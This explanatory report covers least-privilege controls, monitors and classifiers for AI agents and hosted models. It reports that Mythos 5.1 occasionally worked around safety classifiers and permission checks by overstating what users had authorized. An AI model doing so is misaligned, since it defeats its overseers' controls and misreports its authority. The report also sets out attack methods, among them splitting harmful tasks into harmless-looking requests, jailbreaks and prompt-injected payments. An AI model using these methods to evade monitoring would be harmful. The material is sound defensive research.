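Yu and colleagues designed NOMOS for organizations that already have written policies, such as a rule that payments may go only to known recipients. A model translates these policies into rules for tool calls before any agent runs, and ordinary software then enforces the rules. The researchers compared NOMOS with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Alhindi used the banking and chat tasks to test a simpler restriction, which gives the agent only the tools its task needs without setting conditions on how it uses them.

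| Test | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| | Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| | NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Alhindi | All tools available | 48% | 68% |
| | Only the tools needed | 7% | 58% |

The two tests used different models, so the figures are comparable only within each test. In Yu and colleagues' test, Progent lost far more usefulness than the 3 points its developers had found with a different model. However, Yu and colleagues were comparing a rival with their own product. They also used only 16 tasks, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 31 points. The loss in Alhindi's test was not statistically significant. That test was also a best case for security, because Alhindi took the list of necessary tools from the benchmark's own solutions.

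Alhindi uses seL4, a small operating system core based on object capabilities, as the enforcement point. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and computer-checked proofs show that the code matches its specification. Few systems come closer to Anderson's requirement that an enforcement point be small enough to verify, although the proofs do not cover the emulated machine used in this test. Under attack, the model made 2,095 calls to tools it had no permission to use, and seL4 refused them all. Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that attempted every call an attacker would need. seL4 stopped 73% of these attacks, and the rest used only tools that the task required.

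*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a system in which a model draws up a plan from the user's request and the list of tools. Ordinary software compares each tool call with the plan and can pass doubtful calls to a second model. The second model sees the earlier calls but not the text the tools returned, which could contain hidden instructions.

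*Conflux* has a stricter rule, which allows an action only if everyone whose input contributed to the decision has permission for that action. The rule is close to David C's suggestion of lowering an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text. It requires an accurate record of who contributed what, and the paper makes no claim about how much useful work an agent could still do under it.

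### Knowing what a task needs

Many of the attacks that still succeeded involved payments. Under Alhindi's restriction, about half of the successful attacks sent money to the attacker through the payment tool, which the agent needed to pay a bill. In Yu and colleagues' test of Progent, 12 of the 16 attacks that still succeeded came from two requests to pay a bill, neither of which specified the account. A policy based on the request could not specify the recipient, so a payment to the attacker went through. NOMOS blocked payment to the attacker because the account was unknown. For one of the bills, it also blocked the legitimate payment because that account number appeared only in the bill itself.

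An engineer can often read a conventional program's code to work out what access it needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents do not compute fixed tasks. The access they need depends on the request and on what they find while carrying it out. People may respond to this uncertainty by granting too much access, and Silverlock suggests that administrators do so to avoid support requests.

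One remedy is to review the logs and withdraw permissions that agents never use, although an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency. Frequent refusals are weak evidence that a policy is too tight, because an attacker can cause them by repeating a forbidden request. Silverlock would have a person review each proposed change and apply it only to future tasks.

A broad access policy would matter less if agents avoided powerful tools they did not need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines agents that choose a more privileged tool than the task requires. It proposes instructions and further training to make them retry a less privileged tool before using a more privileged one. This might prevent some accidents, but an enforcement point is still needed because a hijacked model may not behave as it was trained to.

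Models that write policies also make mistakes. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn a simulated airline's policy into rules, 37% of the candidate rules had structural defects, compared with 13% for a simulated retailer. One rule required customers to identify themselves before any action, and so blocked the tools that identified them. Other rules allowed too much, which is more dangerous. On AgentDojo's other three groups of tasks, attacks succeeded in up to 14.3% of cases when the rules were compiled without one extra check, and in at most 0.7% when they were compiled with it.

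According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), writing policies by hand is also error-prone, and hostile text could lead Progent to relax its limits during an update. The solver would classify such a change as an expansion, so whoever approves expansions would decide whether to allow it.

That person may approve everything. Silverlock compares constant approval requests to a Windows feature that asked users to confirm so many actions that they stopped paying attention, but offers no measurements for agents. Asking less often should help, and only 6% of Progent's updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Approving them all led to only slightly more successful attacks than refusing them all. However, AgentDojo's designers did not have Progent in mind, and a real attacker might try to obtain a specific expansion of the agent's permissions. Shi and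 colleagues tested an attack adapted to exploit users' mistakes, and report that Progent still reduced its success substantially.

### Sandboxes and network limits

Limiting an agent to a few tools provides little protection if one of them can run arbitrary code, because code can do what many other tools do. Operators can run such an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and limited connections to the outside.

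NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how the company's security testers attacked a range of agents over six months. The agents they could exploit typically had the same weaknesses. Too many people could give the agent orders, the agent could run any code and connect to any address, and passwords and other secrets were stored in plain text where the agent could read them. The most common protection was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge, and the testers routinely got past both.

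Controls outside the model worked better. Agents that responded only to authorized users were much harder to test. When the network blocked outgoing connections, the testers had to rely on conversation with the agent, which was slower and less reliable. They could still often extract secrets this way, because a network rule does not restrict what the agent says in its replies. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping permanent secrets out of the agent's reach and using short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

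A sandbox can contain mistakes. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how several models left their test environments in 2026, some through a software flaw and others through an unintended internet connection.

### How far organizations apply least privilege

In 2025, the security team at ServiceNow, which sells software for running businesses, talked one of the company's own agents into changing employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) describes the incident based on an interview with Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer. The agent handled routine personnel requests and was not supposed to change salaries, but it had access to a function that could. Answering questions about leave would have required only read access to leave balances.

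This was a deliberate test of a single agent, but surveys suggest that overly broad access is common. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers at large organizations for Cequence, a security vendor. Only 33% gave their agents least-privilege access, and the rest relied on broad standing permissions. Yet 94% were confident that their agents did not have too much access, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*, so at least 61% were confident without using least privilege. TechInformed reports that 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorized access, though more than half of those had caught the problem before it did material harm.

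Survey results on how well organizations control their agents vary with the question asked. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, only 46% of security chiefs were confident that they could control what their agents interacted with, and 45% thought they could authorize individual tool calls according to context, which is roughly what Progent does. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 decision-makers in which 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed data and other systems, but only 49% could audit every action an agent took. Only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, the lowest share for any control. An executive at the security company Illumio said that organizations postpone the restrictions until they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes".

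There is some evidence that the restrictions help. Teleport (2026), which sells access controls, interviewed 205 security and infrastructure leaders, 70% of whom said that their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that 76% of organizations with over-privileged AI had experienced incidents, compared with 17% of those that applied least privilege. This is only a correlation, and organizations that limit access carefully are probably careful in other ways too. Security vendors also have an interest in alarming results. Still, nearly all these surveys find organizations struggling with the problem, so most probably haven't solved it.

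### What the limits apply to

An operator with a sound enforcement point can firmly limit which tool calls an agent makes, though several permitted calls may still be harmful in combination. The limit covers one running instance, and only while it runs behind that enforcement point.

In Alhindi's experiments, seL4 confined the program that ran the agent's loop. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, ran elsewhere, and the program reached it over the network. Another OpenAI customer, or anyone with a copy of the model's weights, could connect the same model to any tools they liked.

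Ending the agent's access also does not undo what it has already done. The false bank details in Alhindi's test would have stayed in the payee list after the agent's credentials expired.

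## How permitted services can add up to a forbidden one

An enforcement point usually checks one request at a time. Even if an operator blocks every service on a list of dangerous ones, the agent, or the person giving it orders, may still get the same result by combining permitted services. Computer scientists encountered two versions of this problem long before AI agents existed, one with access rights and one with facts in databases.

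### Whether a right can spread

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to know whether O'Hara could ever come to read a certain file. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) formalized this kind of question. Its model consists of an access matrix and a fixed set of commands that change it. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. Lampson's rule that owners can share their files would be one such command.

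The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can put a given right into a cell that did not have it before. Owners can always share their own files, so the analyst first removes trusted subjects and then checks what the others could do. A right counts as leaked even if the command that adds it also deletes it, because a program could copy the file in the meantime. Inspecting the matrix afterwards can therefore miss a leak.

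Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. An access matrix can imitate the machine: each square of the tape becomes a subject, the symbol on the square becomes a right that the subject holds to itself, and the commands copy the machine's moves. One particular right then appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always answer the safety question could therefore also tell whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which is impossible.

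The undecidability proof needs commands that can keep creating new subjects. Without such commands, an algorithm can always find the answer, but the search may take impractically long. The question stays undecidable even if commands cannot delete rights, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. It becomes decidable if each command performs only one operation, but that restriction rules out even a command that creates a file and makes its creator the owner, which takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected an error in the original analysis of how hard the single-operation case is.

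A particular system can still be analyzed, but designers who want an answer have to choose rules simple enough to allow one.

### A system with an answer

Jones, Lipton and Snyder described such a system, later known as the take-grant model, in the same year. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* reports that the time needed to decide safety in it grows only linearly with the system's size. A subject with a "take" right over another party can copy any right that party holds. A subject with a "grant" right over another party can give that party any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new objects and give up rights.

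Suppose Bob can read a file and Alice cannot. In a graph with Alice, Bob and the file as nodes, whether Alice can still get the file's contents depends on the link between her and Bob.

| Link | Can Alice ever read the file? |
|---|---|
| Alice can take from Bob | Yes, without Bob's help |
| Bob can take from Alice | Yes, if Bob cooperates |
| None | No |

The second row is surprising because the link seems to point the wrong way. Alice creates a new object, such as a folder, and holds both take and grant rights over it. Bob takes from Alice the right to grant to the folder, and uses it to give the folder his right to read the file. Alice then takes the read right from the folder. If everyone in a chain of take or grant links is a subject who can act, a right can travel along it whichever way the links point, so the analyst only has to look for a chain.

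An operator who keeps the rules for passing on access this simple can get a similarly firm answer about agents. But the "no" in the last row applies only to Alice's permission, since Bob might still send her the contents.

### Facts that permitted queries reveal

A database can refuse every forbidden query and still reveal the fact it is supposed to withhold. Security engineers call this the inference problem. Suppose a payroll database never gives out one person's salary but does give totals for groups of three or more. Someone asks two questions and learns that

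- Ana, Ben, Carol and Dev together earn $230,000
- Ana, Ben and Dev together earn $170,000.

Carol therefore earns $60,000, although neither total reveals this by itself. A larger minimum group size would not help, because the same subtraction works with groups of 100 and 99. The database could log the first query and refuse the second, but two colleagues could ask one each and share the answers. The database also cannot account for what people already know. Someone who knows the other three salaries needs only the first total.

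One remedy is to add random error to the answers. If each total could be wrong by several thousand dollars, subtracting one from the other gives only a rough idea of Carol's salary. Differential privacy, a mathematical framework for doing this, limits how much any one person's record can affect the answers. The more queries the database answers, the more error it has to add to keep the same limit, so honest users get less accurate totals.

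### Why checking single answers is not enough

Chatbot companies often check each answer on its own, much as the payroll database checks each query. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that such checks cannot secure a model.

Part of their argument is that a filter cannot always determine what a single answer means. If the answer is a program, the filter has to predict what the program will do, and a theorem closely related to the one about Turing machines rules out a general method for this. If a model can disguise its answer as ordinary text, using a code that only the user knows how to reverse, any harmless-looking text might stand for a harmful one. To catch every such case, a filter would have to block everything.

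Even if a filter classifies every answer correctly, a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. Some malicious software, for example, consists of functions that all have ordinary uses. A filter that checks only one conversation can't determine what the piece is for.

The paper itself raises several of the objections to its argument. Real computers have limited memory, so the undecidability result does not strictly apply to them, although virus detection shows that judging programs is hard in practice. The argument does not cover filters that read a model's internal computation. The user also has to know how to combine the permitted outputs. A model that outputs single letters of the alphabet reveals nothing, because anyone who could put the letters in the right order would already know the text.

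The alphabet example suggests a better question than whether users can ever assemble something forbidden, namely how much closer the permitted answers bring them to it. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to measure this. Suppose an attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of *p* before consulting the model and *p′* afterwards. The leakage is

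*p′* × log(*p′* / *p*).

The logarithm measures how much more confident the attacker has become, and the factor in front gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts 100 times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, even though both are ninefold increases.

An operator could limit the total leakage by withholding some answers at random. In the simplest case, the leaks from separate answers add up, so the operator has to divide the permitted total among all the questions a user may ask. If one answer could leak up to 1 unit and the operator will accept 1 unit over 20 questions, each question may leak only 0.05 units on average. The model could then answer just 5% of the questions the rule covers, no matter who asks. The paper proves that any defence with this kind of guarantee makes the model less useful, the same trade-off as in database privacy.

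Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a further limit on filters. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there can be models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the filter lacks the time the model has to work out what a prompt contains. A filter as powerful as the model would be of little help, since an operator who trusted it could use it in place of the model. The researchers acknowledge that the models in their proof may be contrived. Like the result about access matrices, the proof rules out a method that works in every case but leaves open whether a good filter exists for a particular model.

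The 2023 paper recommends treating this as a security problem, with access controls that separate trusted from untrusted sources. *Position* (Glukhov et al., 2024) also proposes rules about the form of inputs and outputs, which are easier to guarantee than rules about their meaning. In the extreme case, an operator would approve every possible input and output in advance and check all the combinations, which would be secure but would make the model little more than a lookup table.

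### Experiments with split tasks

Refusals by one model offer less protection if an attacker can also use another. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with models that are long out of date. The researchers paired strong models that refused harmful requests with weak ones that tended to comply. The strong model did the difficult but harmless part of a task, and the weak model did the easy but harmful part. The table gives the success rates for three pairs.

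| Task | Better model of the pair, alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | 3% | 43% |
| Hacking scripts | 11% | 22% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | 2% | 30% |

Better refusals would not have prevented this, because the strong model did not have to produce anything harmful. Drexler's rule that a component cannot pass on information it lacks still held, but it gave no protection because the two models together had what the task required. Success rates for both kinds of code tended to rise when either model was more capable.

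The size of the gain depended on the pair. Mistral 7B, a weak model, could write flawed code in 24% of cases on its own and in 50% with a strong model's help. A language model judged whether the code worked. Jones and colleagues did not try very hard to trick the strong models directly, so the experiment does not show that splitting tasks is an attacker's best method.

A test of this kind shows little if the weak model could have answered the questions alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore looked for biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. They found only 50 in a pool of 4,800 candidates that also included cybersecurity questions. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered correctly 1.3% of the time, because it refused nearly every question. When a weak model broke each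 question into harmless-looking ones and combined GPT-5's answers, it was correct 45% to 51% of the time, depending on the method.

The 1.3% makes the gain look larger than it was, because the questions were multiple-choice and an attacker with only the weak model would have done about as well as someone guessing. The gain over guessing is still substantial. It seems to come from getting around refusals, since splitting reduced accuracy on questions that the strong model didn't refuse.

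In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested actions rather than questions. They listed 335 neutral actions in a simulated company's computer systems, such as querying a database or posting a message, and combined them into 253 harmful tasks, including financial crime and tampering with audit records. The tasks used 2.6 services on average. Seven agents received each task once as a single request and once as a series of about six smaller requests, each in a new conversation.

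Six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but at most 17% of the split ones. Splitting the tasks raised their success rates from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh agent refused fewer of the whole tasks, and splitting them roughly doubled its success rate, to 32%. Most of the remaining failures on split tasks came from agents' mistakes rather than refusals. A weak model attempted every whole task but completed none, so the attacks depended on the stronger agents' skill.

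Agent permission policies would prevent some of these attacks. If an agent can do no more than the person giving it orders, an outsider cannot use it to alter records they have no right to alter. The policies offer less protection against an employee who is allowed to use each service. A policy written separately for each request would probably allow most of the steps, because each looks like a reasonable task that needs the tools it uses.

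Attackers already split tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the operators divided a cyberattack among many separate interactions with the company's coding agent.

### Watching whole sequences

If the harm comes from combining requests, a defence has to examine them together. Brown and colleagues tested a defence that stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a language model read them together. Storing the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones makes it harder for an attacker to displace the evidence by sending harmless requests.

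Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With the larger of two detector models, using the stored requests raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. But attackers could cause many more false alarms by mixing in enough harmless requests.

This defence only works if the operator can tell which requests come from the same person. Anderson's scheme also relied on identifying users correctly, but that was more realistic on an Air Force computer than on a public website where one person can open several accounts. An attacker can also spread the requests over several companies, none of which sees the others' records. In an attack like those in the 2024 experiments, the attacker could run the weak model on their own machine, where nobody else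 checks the requests.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 ways of monitoring agents on about 6,200 simulated conversations. Monitors that read the whole conversation so far and judged the agent's latest action did well, with an AUC of about 0.95 on split tasks. They also measured whether the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. In one conversation, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a fraudulent email and sends stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so an alarm at message 71 would come too late.

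Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm in the right period in only 33% to 50% of harmful split tasks. Most of the mistimed alarms were early, which is much better for containment than being late. But early alarms often came during preparations that did no harm themselves. Most of the models tested as monitors also raised alarms in 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step.

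False alarms matter because misuse is rare. One of the better monitors caught 94% of the harmful split tasks while raising alarms in up to 10% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, that monitor could raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each harmful conversation it caught. An operator could not block every flagged user, and would have to either review the alarms or raise the alarm threshold and miss more attacks. Pramod and colleagues also note that good results on their benchmark do not show that a monitor would withstand an attacker trying to evade it.

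### What running code can replace

An agent that can run code can replace any service that only processes information the agent already has, if it can write the program and has enough computing time. Glukhov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that tools like code interpreters can also make up for a model's weaknesses, such as mistakes in arithmetic. With suitable tools or external memory, a model can in principle carry out any computation. A single "run" right in the access matrix therefore gives access to a whole class of services, including some that nobody thought to list.

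Code cannot replace anything that has to come from outside.

| Withheld service | Can code replace it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator or file converter | Yes | The task needs only computation |
| Translator | Partly | The program needs vocabulary from the model or a file |
| Customer database | No | No program can compute records it has never seen |
| Login to another system | Depends on the password | A program can guess short passwords but not long random ones |
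| Bank account | No | The bank holds the money and checks each payment |
| Laboratory | No | A simulation produces numbers, not materials |

Withholding a credential works only if the agent can neither find it nor guess it. A program can try all 10,000 four-digit codes almost instantly if the other system allows unlimited attempts. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. But even a long key gives no protection if somebody has left it in a file that the agent can read, as NVIDIA's testers often found. An agent can also work out data that it isn't allowed to read. For example, it can calculate Carol's salary from two payroll totals that differ only by her pay.

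Unlike most other resources, money can buy many of the others. A bank will not carry out a program's payment order without the right credentials. But if the operator gives the agent even a small budget, the agent may be able to rent a computer elsewhere or pay for a service that the operator refused to provide. An open network connection is similarly general, because code can use it to reach any service that does not require a password or payment.

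An agent can use code to design a machine part or simulate a chemical reaction, but making the part or carrying out the reaction requires equipment. The agent may still be able to get the part made if it can order it from a factory or persuade a person to make it.

A sandbox for an agent that runs code should therefore have no money, stored credentials or open network connection. Limiting computing time also helps, although an agent can do a lot of ordinary computation in a few seconds.

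## Withholding abilities from some users of a hosted model

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach but does not change the model's abilities. The owner of a hosted model can also let one customer use an ability and refuse it to another, even though both use the same model.

The clearest example is the pair Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, made by the American AI company Anthropic. Their *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to users it has vetted.

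Anthropic began with a simpler restriction. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Glasswing started with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everybody once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Version 5.1 of both followed on September 1.

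### From request to answer

Fable's safeguards depend on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect possible misuse. The cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity. If it flags a conversation, a second language model examines the text, and the two results together determine whether the server blocks the request. A request for help with a slow web page will normally pass the probe and get an answer from the full model.

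The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train another model on Claude's answers, and work on building frontier AI systems. When they block a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead and the user gets a notice. A program that calls Fable directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback (Anthropic). The safeguard on AI development at first altered the model's abilities while the model was running, but two days after launch Anthropic replaced that safeguard with the same kind of fallback.

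Sending a blocked harmful request to a weaker fallback model limits the damage to what that model can do. In a test that asked models to exploit known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The fallback also makes a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal would, since the user still gets an answer from a good model.

An operating system can look up whether a program may open a file, but Anthropic's servers have to infer from a conversation which ability it calls on and for what purpose. A filter with much less computing power than the model cannot always do this. The probe partly avoids that problem because it uses the results of the model's own computation, but recognizing a conversation's purpose can take time. The classifiers flagged all but three of 410 attempts at a test of attacks on the Chrome browser's engine,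 but took an average of 27 turns to do so, whereas an access list would have refused the first forbidden request. Anthropic nevertheless reports that Fable made no progress on its cybersecurity tests when the classifiers blocked requests outright.

### Different grants for different users

The terms that Anthropic announced in June amount to an access matrix with abilities as its columns.

| | Most work | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
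|---|---|---|---|
| **General public** | full | restricted | restricted |
| **Glasswing partners** | full | full | restricted |
| **Selected biology researchers** | full | restricted | full |

This is closer to least privilege than a single list of trusted customers would be. A gene therapy laboratory does not need a model that can break into computers, and if an intruder takes over the laboratory's account, the cybersecurity safeguards still apply.

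The arrangement in the third row was only planned in June, but by September Anthropic was running a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gave vetted users Mythos 5.1 with fewer biology restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 also describes a Cyber Verification Program, which offered approved users Claude Opus 5 for security work that Fable would block. Anthropic intended to add Mythos 5.1 to that program soon.

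Companies can also benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. Claude Security, a product available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers get the findings and suggested repairs but cannot use the model for whatever task they like.

OpenAI similarly gives only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners unrestricted access to its models with strong cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic's first programme was for organizations, but by September its programmes also admitted vetted individuals, which made the two companies' approaches more alike.

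Because the model runs on Anthropic's servers, the company can also keep records of traffic, which help it find attacks spread over many requests. It requires all traffic to Mythos-class models to be retained for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Anthropic says it will use the records only for safety, log every time a staff member looks at them, and delete them after 30 days in almost all cases.

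Business customers often don't want a supplier to keep their data. With version 5.1, Anthropic introduced privacy protections that it said were equivalent to keeping no data but still let it act against misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.

### What harmless work loses

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most of those sessions were probably harmless, because misuse is rare. If the classifiers intervene in 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 is malicious, then 39 of every 40 interventions affect a harmless user, even if the classifiers catch every malicious session.

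The safeguards also affect some users much more than others, which an average doesn't show. Many people would never notice them, but a biologist would have at launch, when most questions about biology went to Opus 4.8.

Many of these interventions were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a user who gets past the edge of the blocked area may still be far from anything dangerous. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model.

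The system cards make it possible to estimate the cost, because some tests report scores for both configurations.

| Test | Version | Mythos | Fable | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 5 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 5 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
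| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

The loss is negligible on three of the tests but larger for command-line work, probably because it looks more like hacking. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the safeguards intervened in 20.9% of Fable's trials, and Opus 4.8 completed the rest of the task.

The 3.7-point loss removed more than two-thirds of the new model's advantage over Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% on the same test by itself. The new model's lead was 5.3 points without the safeguards and only 1.6 points with them. Customers who did this kind of work still paid twice the price of Opus.

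Anthropic reduced false alarms in version 5.1. Axios reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. However, the loss on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from about 3 points for Fable 5 to about 5 for Fable 5.1. That increase could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of up to 2 points. A plausible reason the loss might not shrink is that cybersecurity requests still fell back to Opus 4.8 while the main model had improved, so each fallback lost more performance.

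Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If they switch to a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic will have lost customers without containing anything.

### How well the classifiers resist attack

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak works for one task, while a universal one works for most or all tasks in a forbidden area. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, because an attacker who has one does not need to find another for each task.

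Before Fable 5's release, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model and within a few hours got it to answer single questions about attacking computers. About two days later, the testers could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long attacks reliably. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards, produced two jailbreaks, both narrow (Anthropic).

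Anthropic also had an AI system attack the safeguards. The system had up to 400 turns per task and could go back whenever the classifiers blocked it. It completed 57% of its tasks against Opus 4.8 with that model's normal safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had not seen a successful jailbreak of its live system on more realistic ones.

These results show a real improvement, but as Anderson warned about break-in tests, failed attacks do not establish that a system is secure. Anthropic does not claim that they do. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and planned to update them quickly if somebody published a universal jailbreak. It can do this because it hosts the model.

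Users may still be able to get withheld help by combining permitted requests. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying version 5.1 on tasks that each required a working attack on a publicly documented flaw, and reported 11 possible breaches. In 10, its testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those 10 attempts produced a working attack, each with help from a weaker model (Anthropic).

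Anthropic replies that it expects weaker models to do about as well alone. If so, Fable added little to what an attacker already had. But the system card gives no success rate for the weaker models on those tasks.

While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model itself worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Together with a few related problems, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Containment has to prevent such workarounds even when, as in these cases, the model is trying to finish the user's task and shows no sign of a separate goal.

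### Entry through a contractor

Vetting can fail even if the classifiers work perfectly. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations, but unauthorized users reached it through a contractor's environment from the day it launched. Anyone who could get into an approved environment could use its access to the model.

Like the Tymshare customer with the billing records, the intruders had the authority to use Mythos Preview without having permission. Anthropic's list of trusted partners showed which organizations it had approved, but anyone those organizations or their contractors let in, deliberately or not, could also use the model.

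The risk grows with the number of partners. As an invented example, suppose each one has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one such failure that year is about 40%, and with 200 partners it is about 87%. Expanding Glasswing helps more defenders repair their software, but it also gives intruders more places to try to break in.

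A vetted user's access is much easier to withdraw than a copy of the weights. An operator that discovers an intruder using a vetted account can shut it down, and the operator's logs may show what the intruder asked. Granting biology and cybersecurity abilities separately also reduces what any one account can do. But the operator has to discover the intrusion first, and it cannot take back answers the intruder has already received.

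### The export controls on Fable 5

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government effectively shut it down. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw (Anthropic). Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*).

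Amazon and at least five other companies then contacted senior officials on the evening of June 11 and the following morning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 5:30 p.m. on June 12, the White House sent a letter placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls.

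The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The suspension also cut off the defenders Anthropic had vetted.

The speed of the shutdown shows the main advantage of hosting a model. If Anthropic had published the weights, neither the company nor the government could have recalled them. But the shutdown also took a useful tool away from people who had done nothing wrong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next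 day.

Anthropic argued that the bypass had revealed nothing dangerous. In its own tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and two from other companies, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

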